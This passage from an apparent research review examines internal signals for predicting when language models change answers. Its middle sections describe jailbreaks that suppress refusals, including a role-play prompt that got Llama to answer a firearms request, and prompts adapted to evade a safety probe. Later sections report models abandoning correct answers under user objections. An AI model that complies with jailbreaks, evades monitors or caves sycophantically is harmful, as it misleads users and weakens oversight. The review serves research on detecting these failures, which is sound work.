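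Other detectors use more than one number. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the output probabilities of the first few tokens. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks how entropy at intermediate layers changes from token to token within the prompt. Its working hypothesis is that most of the signal does not come from the overall level of uncertainty, which fits the reversal in Vicuna.

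### Probes on unseen attacks

A probe can also learn to predict directly whether a harmful request will succeed, whereas the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) screen for harmful requests. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built 10,800 prompts from 300 harmful requests and 35 kinds of attack, then recorded which ones got a harmful answer from each of five models. Their probes used only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the layers, so they predicted the outcome before the model had written anything.

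The probes' accuracy on kinds of attack seen in training was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from detecting which attack was used. Against Ministral-8B, the median attack succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%, so the choice of attack alone would help predict success. The data was also split at random, so versions of the same request almost certainly appeared in both the training and test sets.

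Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful kinds of attack out of the training data in turn. On the unseen attack, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, where all the probes generalized better and which they describe as not fine-tuned for safety.

For the attacks they were trained on, the probes detected patterns that affect whether a model refuses. When Kirch and colleagues pushed the hidden states toward the pattern that a nonlinear probe associated with failed jailbreaks, models refused more often. But these results suggest that different attacks work through different internal changes. If so, a probe that predicts whether known attacks will succeed offers little protection against a new one.

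Any such signal can also stop being useful once someone optimizes against it. The probe from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts adapted to evade it.

### Indecision or confident compliance?

The reversal in Vicuna suggests that some jailbreaks leave the model with little indecision to detect. Kumar and Ahuja tried to restore the refusal with as few edits as possible, to find out what changes inside a model when a particular jailbreak succeeds.

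They ran a refused request and its successful jailbreak version through the same model and compared the probabilities of the first token, $p_o$ for the original and $p_j$ for the jailbreak, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_i p_{o,i} \ln\frac{p_{o,i}}{p_{j,i}}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A sparse autoencoder supplied the list of features, as in the X-ray research. Kumar and Ahuja estimated how much the divergence would fall if each feature, at each token of the jailbreak prompt, were set to its value in the refused request. They made the change with the largest estimated drop, recalculated, and repeated this up to 20 times.

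In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average to restore the first token of the refusal. In Gemma-3-27B it took about nine, from layer 36 onward. Two earlier methods often failed even with 20 changes. The number of changes doesn't measure how close the model was to refusing, because each change can be large.

One example looks more like confident misclassification than indecision. A role-play prompt had led Llama to answer a request about illegal firearms, and two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed Llama's detection of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary coding task.

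This reading is plausible for layer 11 but less certain elsewhere. At layer 3, the last of the five changes strengthened a feature for harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread what that feature represents. Matching the two prompts' tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order, so the method may locate the important changes less precisely than it appears to.

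Models may also recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Kumar and Ahuja cite a 2023 study in which the model correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. *HARC* suggests this may happen because some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a jailbreak could succeed without a near-tie between refusing and complying, and without the model believing the request is harmless. A probe for harm might still detect the request, but that signal wouldn't show whether the model would refuse.

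There is some evidence for indecision in weak models. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) compared hidden states from refusals and compliant replies in two small models. When requests were placed in published jailbreak templates, the gap between the two groups shrank from 6.78 to 3.97 standard deviations in Phi-3.5-mini and from 1.58 to 0.36 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. If both groups follow bell curves, the AUROC for telling them apart falls from 0.87 to 0.60 in Qwen but stays above 0.99 in Phi.

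The overlap in Qwen could mean that its hidden states lie near the boundary. It could also come from bad labels, because 31% of that model's replies to the templates were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance. Across Pal's 12 models, agreement between the automatic judge and a human reviewer fell steadily as the jailbreak success rate rose. Probes trained on such a judge's labels therefore have the least reliable training data for the most vulnerable models.

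In Pal's results, the templates multiplied the odds of success by 6 to 18 in every model, a shift of 1.7 to 2.9 on the logit scale, and hardly changed the models' ranking. If the odds for each individual request rose tenfold, a shift of 2.3, a request with a 10% chance of success would rise to 53%, and one with a 1% chance only to 9%. The least certain refusals would then be the first to flip, and indecision measured on the plain request would help predict which requests succeed with a template.

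But Pal's rates are averages over 400 requests. The same averages could arise if the templates left most refusals untouched and completely reversed a few firm ones. Telling these two explanations apart would require measuring how stable each refusal is when the request is plain, then checking which requests the jailbreaks unlock. Larsen measured how stable the responses to plain requests were but didn't try jailbreaks on those requests. Park and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues took their measurements with the attack already in the prompt.

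## What does disagreement among internal readings add?

Two readings of the same model can disagree. A model may rate its answer as doubtful while giving it a high token probability, or favor one option in its middle layers and another in the last. An answer with such mixed support might be easier to change, in which case the disagreement would itself be a warning sign. There are four kinds of disagreement to consider.

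| Readings compared | How to compute the disagreement | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained for the same target | Spread of their scores on one hidden state | A hidden state unlike the training data |
| Layers of one model | Number of times the leading answer changes, or the layer where it settles | An answer that won late |
| Confidence measures | Difference between their values, or between how they move after a message | Measures that track different things |
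| Separate models | Spread of their answers to one question | Errors that the models don't share |

Most of the evidence concerns confidence measures, and almost all of it tests something other than flips.

### Four signals in one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four signals through the same short conversations. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, the user sent one message about each answer, and the model answered again. The signals were:

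- Stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes.
- Sequence likelihood, $\exp\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ln p_t\big)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th of the answer's $n$ tokens.
- A frozen probe, which reads the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the answer tokens. Tran trained it to predict whether first answers were correct and never retrained it on later turns.
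- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when it has to label its own answer true or false.

The model got 119 questions right and 81 wrong at first. The table shows how each message affected the answers and how far each signal's average moved.

| User's message | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
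| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Most of the 15 answers abandoned in the last row are scoring artifacts, because the first answer was already an acceptable variant of the right one.

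When the user only asked again, stated confidence fell and likelihood rose, although the answers hardly changed. Likelihood probably rose because text that already appears in the conversation is easier to predict. P(True) barely moved until the user promoted a wrong answer, and then it fell by 0.85 on the answers the model abandoned. An alarm triggered by a drop in "confidence" would therefore behave quite differently depending on which measure it used.

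After the user promoted a wrong answer, stated confidence also became a better guide to correctness than likelihood or the probe. Beforehand, likelihood, the probe and P(True) all ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. Afterward, likelihood fell to 0.63 and the probe to 0.65, while stated confidence rose to 0.73 and P(True) stayed at 0.86.

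Qwen2.5-7B was the only model that showed this exact pattern, and the only one whose stated confidence fell after all four messages. In four other models, likelihood usually still rose when the user asked again, but the probe's average score fell in three of them. The signals disagreed in every model, but in different ways.

Tran's other main result is that answers follow the answer a user supplies and almost never change because of the user's stance alone. This holds for correcting wrong answers, but not for abandoning correct ones. A bare "I think that's wrong" corrected 12 wrong answers and overturned 71 of the 119 correct ones. Oddly, the objection that named a wrong answer overturned less than half as many, whereas Yao and colleagues found that naming an alternative made models switch more often.

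### Persistence, or a probe losing its grip?

When the user asked again, the frozen probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on the 81 answers that stayed wrong. When the user supplied the right answer, the score rose by 0.64 on the answers the model corrected, but also by 0.27 on the 16 that stayed wrong. A measure of truth should rise only on the corrected answers. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is true.

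The probe's fit to its training data could also explain the pattern Tran reports. The probe had 3,584 weights and only 200 training questions, and it separated the right and wrong answers in that data perfectly, so wrong answers started with scores near 0 and correct ones near 1. Almost any change in the hidden state would then raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of correct ones.

A rerun gives better evidence because the probe scored only questions it had not been trained on. On Qwen2.5-7B, its score for answers that stayed wrong after a repeated question still rose by 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39). The score rose by 0.20 on Llama-3-8B and by 0.07 on Qwen2-7B, where the interval included zero. It fell on Mistral-7B and Phi-4. On Qwen2.5-14B, it fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. The evidence for the finding therefore comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B,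 with some support from Llama-3-8B.

Even there, wrong answers start with lower scores on average, so their scores would rise if the second turn only made the probe less accurate. Scores for correct answers that the model keeps could distinguish the two explanations. On unseen questions, these scores should hold or rise if the probe tracks persistence, and fall if it is losing accuracy.

Neither of Tran's forecasting tests showed a clear benefit from the probe. Tran preregistered the hypothesis that the probe would predict correctness after a misleading suggestion better than stated confidence does, but its advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero. In a later test on three models, the probe's score after the second answer did not predict which wrong answers the models would keep when the user supplied the right one (AUROC 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, all compatible with chance).

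How strongly the 81 persistent errors resisted correction depended on what was tried. Asking again through the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none, but supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. A sentence retrieved from a document worked 67% to 76% of the time across four models if it contained the answer, and 2% to 12% of the time if it didn't.

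### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Stated confidence may go its own way because it reflects something other than the evidence for an answer. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the same rating predicted two outcomes:

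$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For stated confidence, the average difference was 0.16. For token probabilities, it was close to zero.

A positive difference could arise without any special link to commitment. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below a cutoff, the rating will predict abstention almost perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that didn't reason first, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

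Hidden states showed the same result more strongly. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. That was about 0.12 higher than all the confidence measures combined. A second probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for predicting abstention was 0.68.

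The position of this reading matters for predicting whether a model will change its answer under pushback. Lee's reversal probes used the hidden state before the first answer, but a system could also read the state after the answer and before the user objects. We don't know whether that would help, because Kumaran predicted abstention, and a model might withhold an answer it would never change or commit to one it would drop at the first challenge.

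### What the angle between two probes shows

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two probes on a model's hidden state. One predicted how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 samples, and the other predicted the confidence the model states. Both worked reasonably well on Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model stores its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

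The angle between the two directions depends heavily on the method and the prompt. When the directions were computed as differences between group averages, their cosine reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

A small cosine is also weak evidence that two signals are separate. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space are typically almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Even probes trained to detect the same thing can point in quite different directions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 comments, and the average cosine between them was only 0.25.

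Such probes may still agree on almost every case. The correlation between two probes' raw scores is

$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If the hidden states vary mostly along a few directions that both probes read in the same way, $r$ can be close to 1 while the cosine is small. Disagreement between probes therefore has to come from their scores on actual cases, not from their weights.

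When the scores differ, the probes may be measuring different things. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the pair of instructions used to create a deception probe's training data explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes performed. Two probes labeled "deception" could disagree because they detect different kinds of deception, in which case their disagreement would be weak evidence that the model is undecided.

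### Do probe readings survive rounding?

Disagreement between probes would be useless if rounding alone could produce it. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested this with 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri changed the batch size and number format and counted how often the same probe classified the same example differently.

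| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The probes' verdicts were very stable, changing mainly when rounding had flipped a token and the model had then written different text. In the 16-bit format with the coarsest rounding, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt but 2.1% of the model's first tokens, because the two leading tokens are often nearly tied and these probes' verdicts are seldom close. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

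Sentiment and spam are easy to classify, though. A probe that predicts flips with an AUROC of 0.8 has many more cases near its decision boundary, so rounding would probably change its predictions more often. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so the results don't show how much the random training seed affects a probe's predictions.

### When a probe contradicts the answer

A probe's reading can also differ from what the model is about to print. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models a list of eight nouns, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. When the models gave the wrong task, a probe still identified the right one from the hidden state about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight.

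They turned this into a score by giving the probe's confidence a sign:

$$c = \begin{cases} +\text{probe confidence} & \text{if the probe and the model agree} \\ -\text{probe confidence} & \text{if they disagree} \end{cases}$$

A low $c$ means the probe confidently favors a different answer. This score detected errors better than the model's margin did, by 0.079 AUROC (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence without the sign was no better than the margin, so the improvement came from the disagreement. But the gain over plain entropy was only 0.025, and its interval included zero.

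An answer that the hidden state contradicts might well be easy to flip. When Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the hidden state toward the probe's choice, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 points. This shows that a deliberate edit can bring out the alternative answer, but they didn't test whether rewording the question or raising an objection would do the same.

### Layers that favor different answers

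The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step at an earlier layer to see which answer is leading there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that earlier layers may store information in a form that the final scoring step isn't suited to read. An apparent change of answer between layers can therefore be an artifact of the reading. The tuned lens refines the method by training a small correction for each layer.

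Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to find the layer from which the final answer stays ranked first. Across five models and 11 sets of multiple-choice questions, wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than correct ones. The correlation was nearly always in that direction but weak, and in 80% of the pairings of model and question set it was below 0.30, or less than 9% of the variance. The models mostly settled at about the same layers whether they were right or wrong.

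The number of times a model's answer switches between layers may only repeat information already in the final margin. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that three vision-language models switched between "yes" and "no" more often from layer to layer when the image was noisier or the object less prominent, but less prominent objects also lowered confidence at the last layer. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty separated sound answers from hallucinated ones best at the last layer, and less well several layers earlier.

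*Listen to the Layers* (2026) measures disagreement by the angle between the hidden states of different layers, without converting those states into answers. As with reworded questions, a hidden state can change a lot without affecting the answer, so a large angle doesn't necessarily mean indecision.

Only *Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines layers and flips together. It traces, layer by layer, how far the correct answer leads the incorrect one on questions that a model answered correctly until they were paraphrased. These are a few illustrative cases chosen because the answers flipped, so they can't show whether stable answers have different traces.

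### Disagreement between separate models

The best results for disagreement come from comparing whole models. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models imitate survey respondents in 12 countries on 60 questions and compared the results with real surveys. The study counted an estimate as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points, and it excluded cases too close to call. For differences between two countries, the spread of the six models' estimates identified invalid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of their combined answers.

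Entropy is a weak baseline here, because a truly divided population has high entropy even if the models imitate it perfectly. A stronger baseline, the spread among repeated samples pooled over all six models, did just as well, reaching 0.88. Within a single model, however, that spread was nearly useless for five of the six (0.51 to 0.58), while disagreement with the other models reached 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates.

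For estimates about a single country, the AUROC of disagreement was only 0.71. Zerhoudi explains the difference by splitting each model's estimate into the true value, an error that all the models share, and a remainder:

$$\theta_s = \theta_{\text{true}} + b + \iota_s, \qquad \sum_s \iota_s = 0$$

The spread across models depends only on the remainders $\iota_s$. If every model is wrong by the same $b$, disagreement is zero. Zerhoudi found that shared error made up 58% of the total error variance. About two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so that part canceled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's.

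This evidence concerns models and invalid estimates, and it doesn't carry over to probes. The six models had different weights and came from four families. Probes for one target read the same hidden state and usually learn from the same labels, so they probably share even more of their errors than the models do.

### What a direct test would have to show

No one seems to have published a test of whether disagreement among probes for the same target, or among layers, predicts flips. The stability score of Dies and colleagues comes closest, but it uses one probe across many contexts. Their results also suggest that some fragility comes from the claim itself. The claims that were less stable than their probability implied tended to be the same across models, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 depending on the subject.

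Some evidence supports looking for a signal beyond the margin. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) studied models that had given the answer suggested by a hint, and tried to predict whether they would have given it without the hint. On questions where whether the model would have done so depended on the wording, the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on other questions. Every predictor did worse on those questions, but probes trained on the model's hidden states did best on average.

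Extra probes on a stored hidden state take almost no extra compute. The main difficulty is that the spread of their scores can simply reflect a near-tie. As with rounding shifts, the same small difference before the final conversion to a probability changes that probability far more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. The spread would therefore be largest where the average score is near 50%, even if the probes' underlying disagreement were the same everywhere. A useful test would measure the spread before the conversion and would have to show that it improves on the average probe score, the margin and the entropy together.

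In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) show how hard it can be for a probe to outperform token entropy. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B answered that question correctly, with 36 joules, in all four versions, but the probability of that answer fell by almost two thirds between the first and the last. A probe predicted which problems would show a large drop with an AUROC of 0.760, while a classifier that used only token entropy, trained on the same labels, reached 0.727. When they scored both on the same resampled sets of problems, the two performed about equally well.

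The probe also averaged the hidden states from all four versions, an advantage that a forecast wouldn't have. A separately tuned probe that read just one version reached 0.747. The sample of 135 problems was too small to establish a difference of 0.03, so a study of probe disagreement would need a much larger one to detect a gain of that size. It would also need to record actual flips, since a large drop in probability can leave the answer unchanged.

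## How can a test of these predictors mislead?

A predictor can get a high AUROC because of how researchers built the test. Many of the documented cases involve probes that predict errors, which researchers study far more often than flips, but the same flaws in test design would also inflate a flip predictor's score.

### When the signal and the flip share a source

In the X-ray study, entropy and flips both depend on the same logit margin, so Sadanandan and Behzadan expected some link between them.

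The margin can score not far below the reported AUROC of 0.82 even when no question is especially sensitive to wording. Suppose half of a model's answers have a margin of 1, half have a margin of 4, and rewording adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every margin. About 31% of the first group and 2% of the second then flip, which gives the margin an AUROC of 0.76. The margin is a good predictor of flips here, but the score can't show that the model is also fragile in some other way.

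The circularity is worse when the signal contains part of the outcome. For example, Zhang and Chen's rule for predicting compliance used a logit measured after the pressure.

A signal and its label can also be linked because both depend on a third factor, such as the length of the reply. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty measures under seven automatic ways of grading answers. Several of the measures depend on length. For example, the probability of a whole reply is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks with every token. Some graders also depend on length, because they count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. Under those graders, counting the tokens or characters in a reply was competitive with the uncertainty measures, but it came last when the grader was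 a language model.

Random grading errors only move an AUROC toward 0.5, but errors that correlate with the signal can raise or lower it. A study that detected flips in free text by comparing the words of two replies would have the same risk.

### What a probe has to beat

Whether a probe looks useful can depend on the baseline. Mishra and colleagues' probe for sensitivity to irrelevant details had an AUROC 0.11 higher than a classifier based on word counts. Its lead over token entropy was small, and the 95% interval, from −0.074 to 0.141, includes zero. When they set the probe and token entropy to wrongly flag 10% of the insensitive problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%.

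Topic and difficulty are often enough to predict errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of questions, which the model answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. A probe for correctness beat the best baseline built from the prompt and its category by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise between test folds. But on a different task, telling refusals from made-up answers, the probe beat word counts by 7.4 points.

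Kirin found a similar effect of difficulty on 1,164 logic questions. Adding hidden states to token confidence raised the AUROC for predicting correctness by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of proof steps, the gain fell to 0.053, and the interval for this gain included zero.

Comparing two answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. In that test, Kirin's probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs, so it detected more than difficulty. But a classifier that counted words in the same text did as well, at 75%. The equivalent test for flips would take one question and compare two rewordings, or two objections, where only one of the two changes the model's answer.

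A probe can also score very well on its own but add almost nothing to a baseline that doesn't use hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked models to recall the identifiers of known software weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted a reply as wrong if an identifier didn't exist. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.944. Predicting errors from the identifier's text alone gave 0.983. A baseline combining text, token scores and repeated samples reached 0.989, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.991.

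Hidden states helped more on multiple-choice questions, but the gain depended on the baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full reply.

A weak baseline can miss a confound. Duszenko looked for the word "user" in sentences that committed a model to a wrong suggestion. This predicted little (50% to 56% accuracy), and Duszenko concluded that vocabulary alone wasn't a confound. But a classifier that used all the words reached 72% to 77% on the same task, so vocabulary did matter.

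A test can also mislead when its baseline is included but has almost no effect. In earlier versions of Kirin's work, the combined predictor compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a handful of simple features. In one dataset, the simple features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the combined predictor was effectively the probe alone.

Even an AUROC of 0.5, the score expected by chance, can be the wrong baseline. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies questions about financial documents, trained a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. The probe still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.625, because the hidden states carry some information about the input text. On that data, a probe of the trained model should be compared with 0.625, not 0.5.

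### The best of many layers

A model with 36 layers gives a researcher 36 probes to choose from. Suppose each has a true AUROC of 0.60, and chance moves each measured value by about 0.03. If these errors were independent, the best of the 36 would score about 0.66 on average. Neighboring layers hold similar information, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

Lee's first analysis reported the best layer after seeing all the scores, which inflated the probe's AUROC by about 0.02. That is large next to the gains of 0.04 to 0.06 over confidence that Lee later reported, although those gains are for the combination, not the probe alone. Lee corrected the error by choosing the layer within each training fold and scoring it on questions not used to choose it.

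Cross-validation doesn't prevent this bias unless the layer is chosen using only the training data in each fold. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) points out that reporting the best cross-validated average among several candidates amounts to selecting on the test folds. Duszenko searched the last quarter of each model's layers and reported the one with the highest validation accuracy, so those accuracies are probably a little too high. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding in advance to use the layer 70% of the way through each model.

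Smaller choices matter when a result is close. In Kirin's test with the question features, the way a computer broke ties determined which questions went into which fold. Across 31 random tie orders, the gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in only 16.

### Directions that look alike with random labels

Lee first tried to show that abandoning correct answers and correcting wrong ones share an internal signal. The test compared two directions in the model's hidden states. The first was the difference between the average hidden states for correct answers the model kept and those it abandoned. The second was the same difference for wrong answers the model kept and those it corrected. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.785, which looks like strong evidence of a shared cause.

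Lee then shuffled the labels, which made the groups meaningless, and the cosine still reached 0.6 to 0.9. In the raw data, its sign reversed between two runs that differed only in their labels, and Lee withdrew the measurement.

Two differences between group averages can have a large cosine even when the groups are random, because the entries of a hidden state are strongly correlated. If most of the variation lies along a few directions, the difference between almost any two group averages will lie mostly along them too. For example, when a single direction accounts for 80% of the variance, two differences computed from random groups will often have a cosine above 0.6 or below -0.6. Rescaling each entry to the same variance doesn't help, because the entries remain correlated.

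Lee replaced the comparison with a test of whether a probe trained on wrong answers could rank correct ones. An uninformative probe scores 0.5 on this test, whatever the shape of the data.

### The same question in training and test data

A probe can score well by recognizing test questions that reword its training questions or share a subject with them. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark with several questions about each scientist. When they put all the questions about a scientist in either the training or the test data, a hidden-state probe on Llama detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.730 (a table in the paper gives 0.765). When they split the questions at random, the AUROC was 0.904. The random-split test also used single splits instead of full cross-validation, which could explain a small part of the rise.

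Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a pair was split between the training and test data, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label, which was wrong. Its accuracy was 24%, compared with 56% when pairs were not split.

Overlap between training and test data can raise or lower a probe's score, and *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both effects. One probe scored 84.5% on a test set that contained exact mirror images of its training rows. Another scored 21.75%, well below chance, because 74% of its test replies had their opposite-labeled partner in the training data.

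Random splitting doesn't always matter. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by less than 0.003 in five models. But researchers can't know this without running the grouped test, and they have to group by the right unit. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested on Boston X-ray questions that weren't in the training data, but some of the images were in both sets. Their Spanish data came from another hospital and didn't have this overlap.

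### A high score for a useless model

The base version of LLaVA-RAD, an X-ray model, answered "yes" almost 90% of the time and still had an AUROC of 0.95. To see how, suppose a model answers "yes" with a large margin to 980 of 1,000 questions, whatever the image shows. It is nearly tied between "yes" and "no" on the other 20, and 15 of those answers flip. The margin then has an AUROC of 0.997, because all 15 flips rank below 980 of the 985 stable answers.

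Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the fine-tuned LLaVA-RAD as the real check on their result, even though fine-tuning lowered its AUROC to 0.83. Studies should therefore always report the model's accuracy and flip rate alongside an AUROC for flips.

### What a finite number of draws can show

Studies that estimate indecision by sampling often call a model certain when all its draws agree. Setting the chance of missing a rarer answer, $(1-q)^n$, to 5% gives the largest probability $q$ that $n$ unanimous draws leave plausible:

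$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Unanimous draws | Share a different answer could still have |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |

For most of the stories on which all 21 of Huang and Zhang's draws agreed, the chance of a different answer was probably below the 13% limit. But a flip on one of those stories doesn't prove that the model's answer was settled before it changed.

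Whether a model flips can also vary from one reply to the next, so a test that samples only one reply may miss it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, drew 20 replies to each objection because greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can hide caving entirely. A model that caves in 20% of its sampled replies may never cave under greedy decoding.

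Labeling each question by a single random reply has the opposite drawback, since it can make a perfect predictor look mediocre. Suppose half of the questions have a 10% chance of flipping and half have a 50% chance. A predictor that gave these exact chances would still get an AUROC of only 0.74, because the flips within each half are random.

### Differences that nobody intended

A changing date in Cooper and colleagues' prompts made outputs differ between GPUs in up to 37.6% of comparisons. The differences looked just like hardware noise, and they affected the ordinary model and the versions with more precise arithmetic alike. Outputs also differed between random seeds, which was one clue to the problem because seeds have no effect on greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the date in all the experiments they reported. Comparing the exact tokens that enter the model would also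 expose the problem.

A template error can hide a signal, too. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a Mistral model that received its start-of-text marker twice, once from the chat template and once from the tokenizer. A probe on that model scored 0.534, close to chance. Removing the duplicate marker changed both the score and the choice of layer.

Pushback experiments are especially easy to confound, because an objection has many features besides the one under study. SycEval, a published benchmark, reported that models cave more to objections that come before their answer than to those that come after it. Gupta and colleagues noticed that at the two mildest of the benchmark's four levels of objection, only the early objections named an alternative answer. They added a late objection that also names one.

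In Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised the share of replies that adopted it by 48.9 points. When both versions named an answer, early objections had 33.1 points less effect than late ones. In three of the five combinations of model and task tested, the timing effect was the opposite of the one SycEval claims.

When the instruction about answer format was moved from the objection to the question, caving on the same 36 questions rose by 19.0 points in one small model and fell by 7.8 in another. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, so position may not explain all of the change. A probe trained on either version could learn features of the template.

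### A fair test

A test that avoids these problems could be quite short:

1. **Fix the signal first.** Choose the layer, token position, definition of a flip and method of analysis before collecting outcomes. Read the signal before the disturbance.
2. **Run a matched control.** Repeat each conversation without the objection or rewording and keep everything else the same, down to the tokens. Sample both versions several times. A signal that predicts changes equally well in the control is measuring ordinary resampling.
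3. **Hold out questions and disturbances.** Keep every version of a question, and anything that shares its image or subject, on one side of the split. Keep at least one kind of disturbance out of training. Lee used a single objection, so those results can't show whether the probe would work on another.
4. **Start from confidence.** Train a baseline on confidence, the margin and simple features of the question, then add the new signal. The result to report is the gain, $\text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{signal}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$, along with accuracy and the flip rate.
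5. **Cluster the intervals by question.** Compute intervals by resampling whole questions with all their rewordings, because outcomes for the same question tend to agree. With $m$ rewordings of each of $n$ questions and a correlation $\rho$ between outcomes for the same question, an average such as the flip rate is only as precise as one from $nm/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent outcomes. For 500 questions, six rewordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 outcomes are worth about 860.

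## Are these signals good enough to decide when a model should defer?

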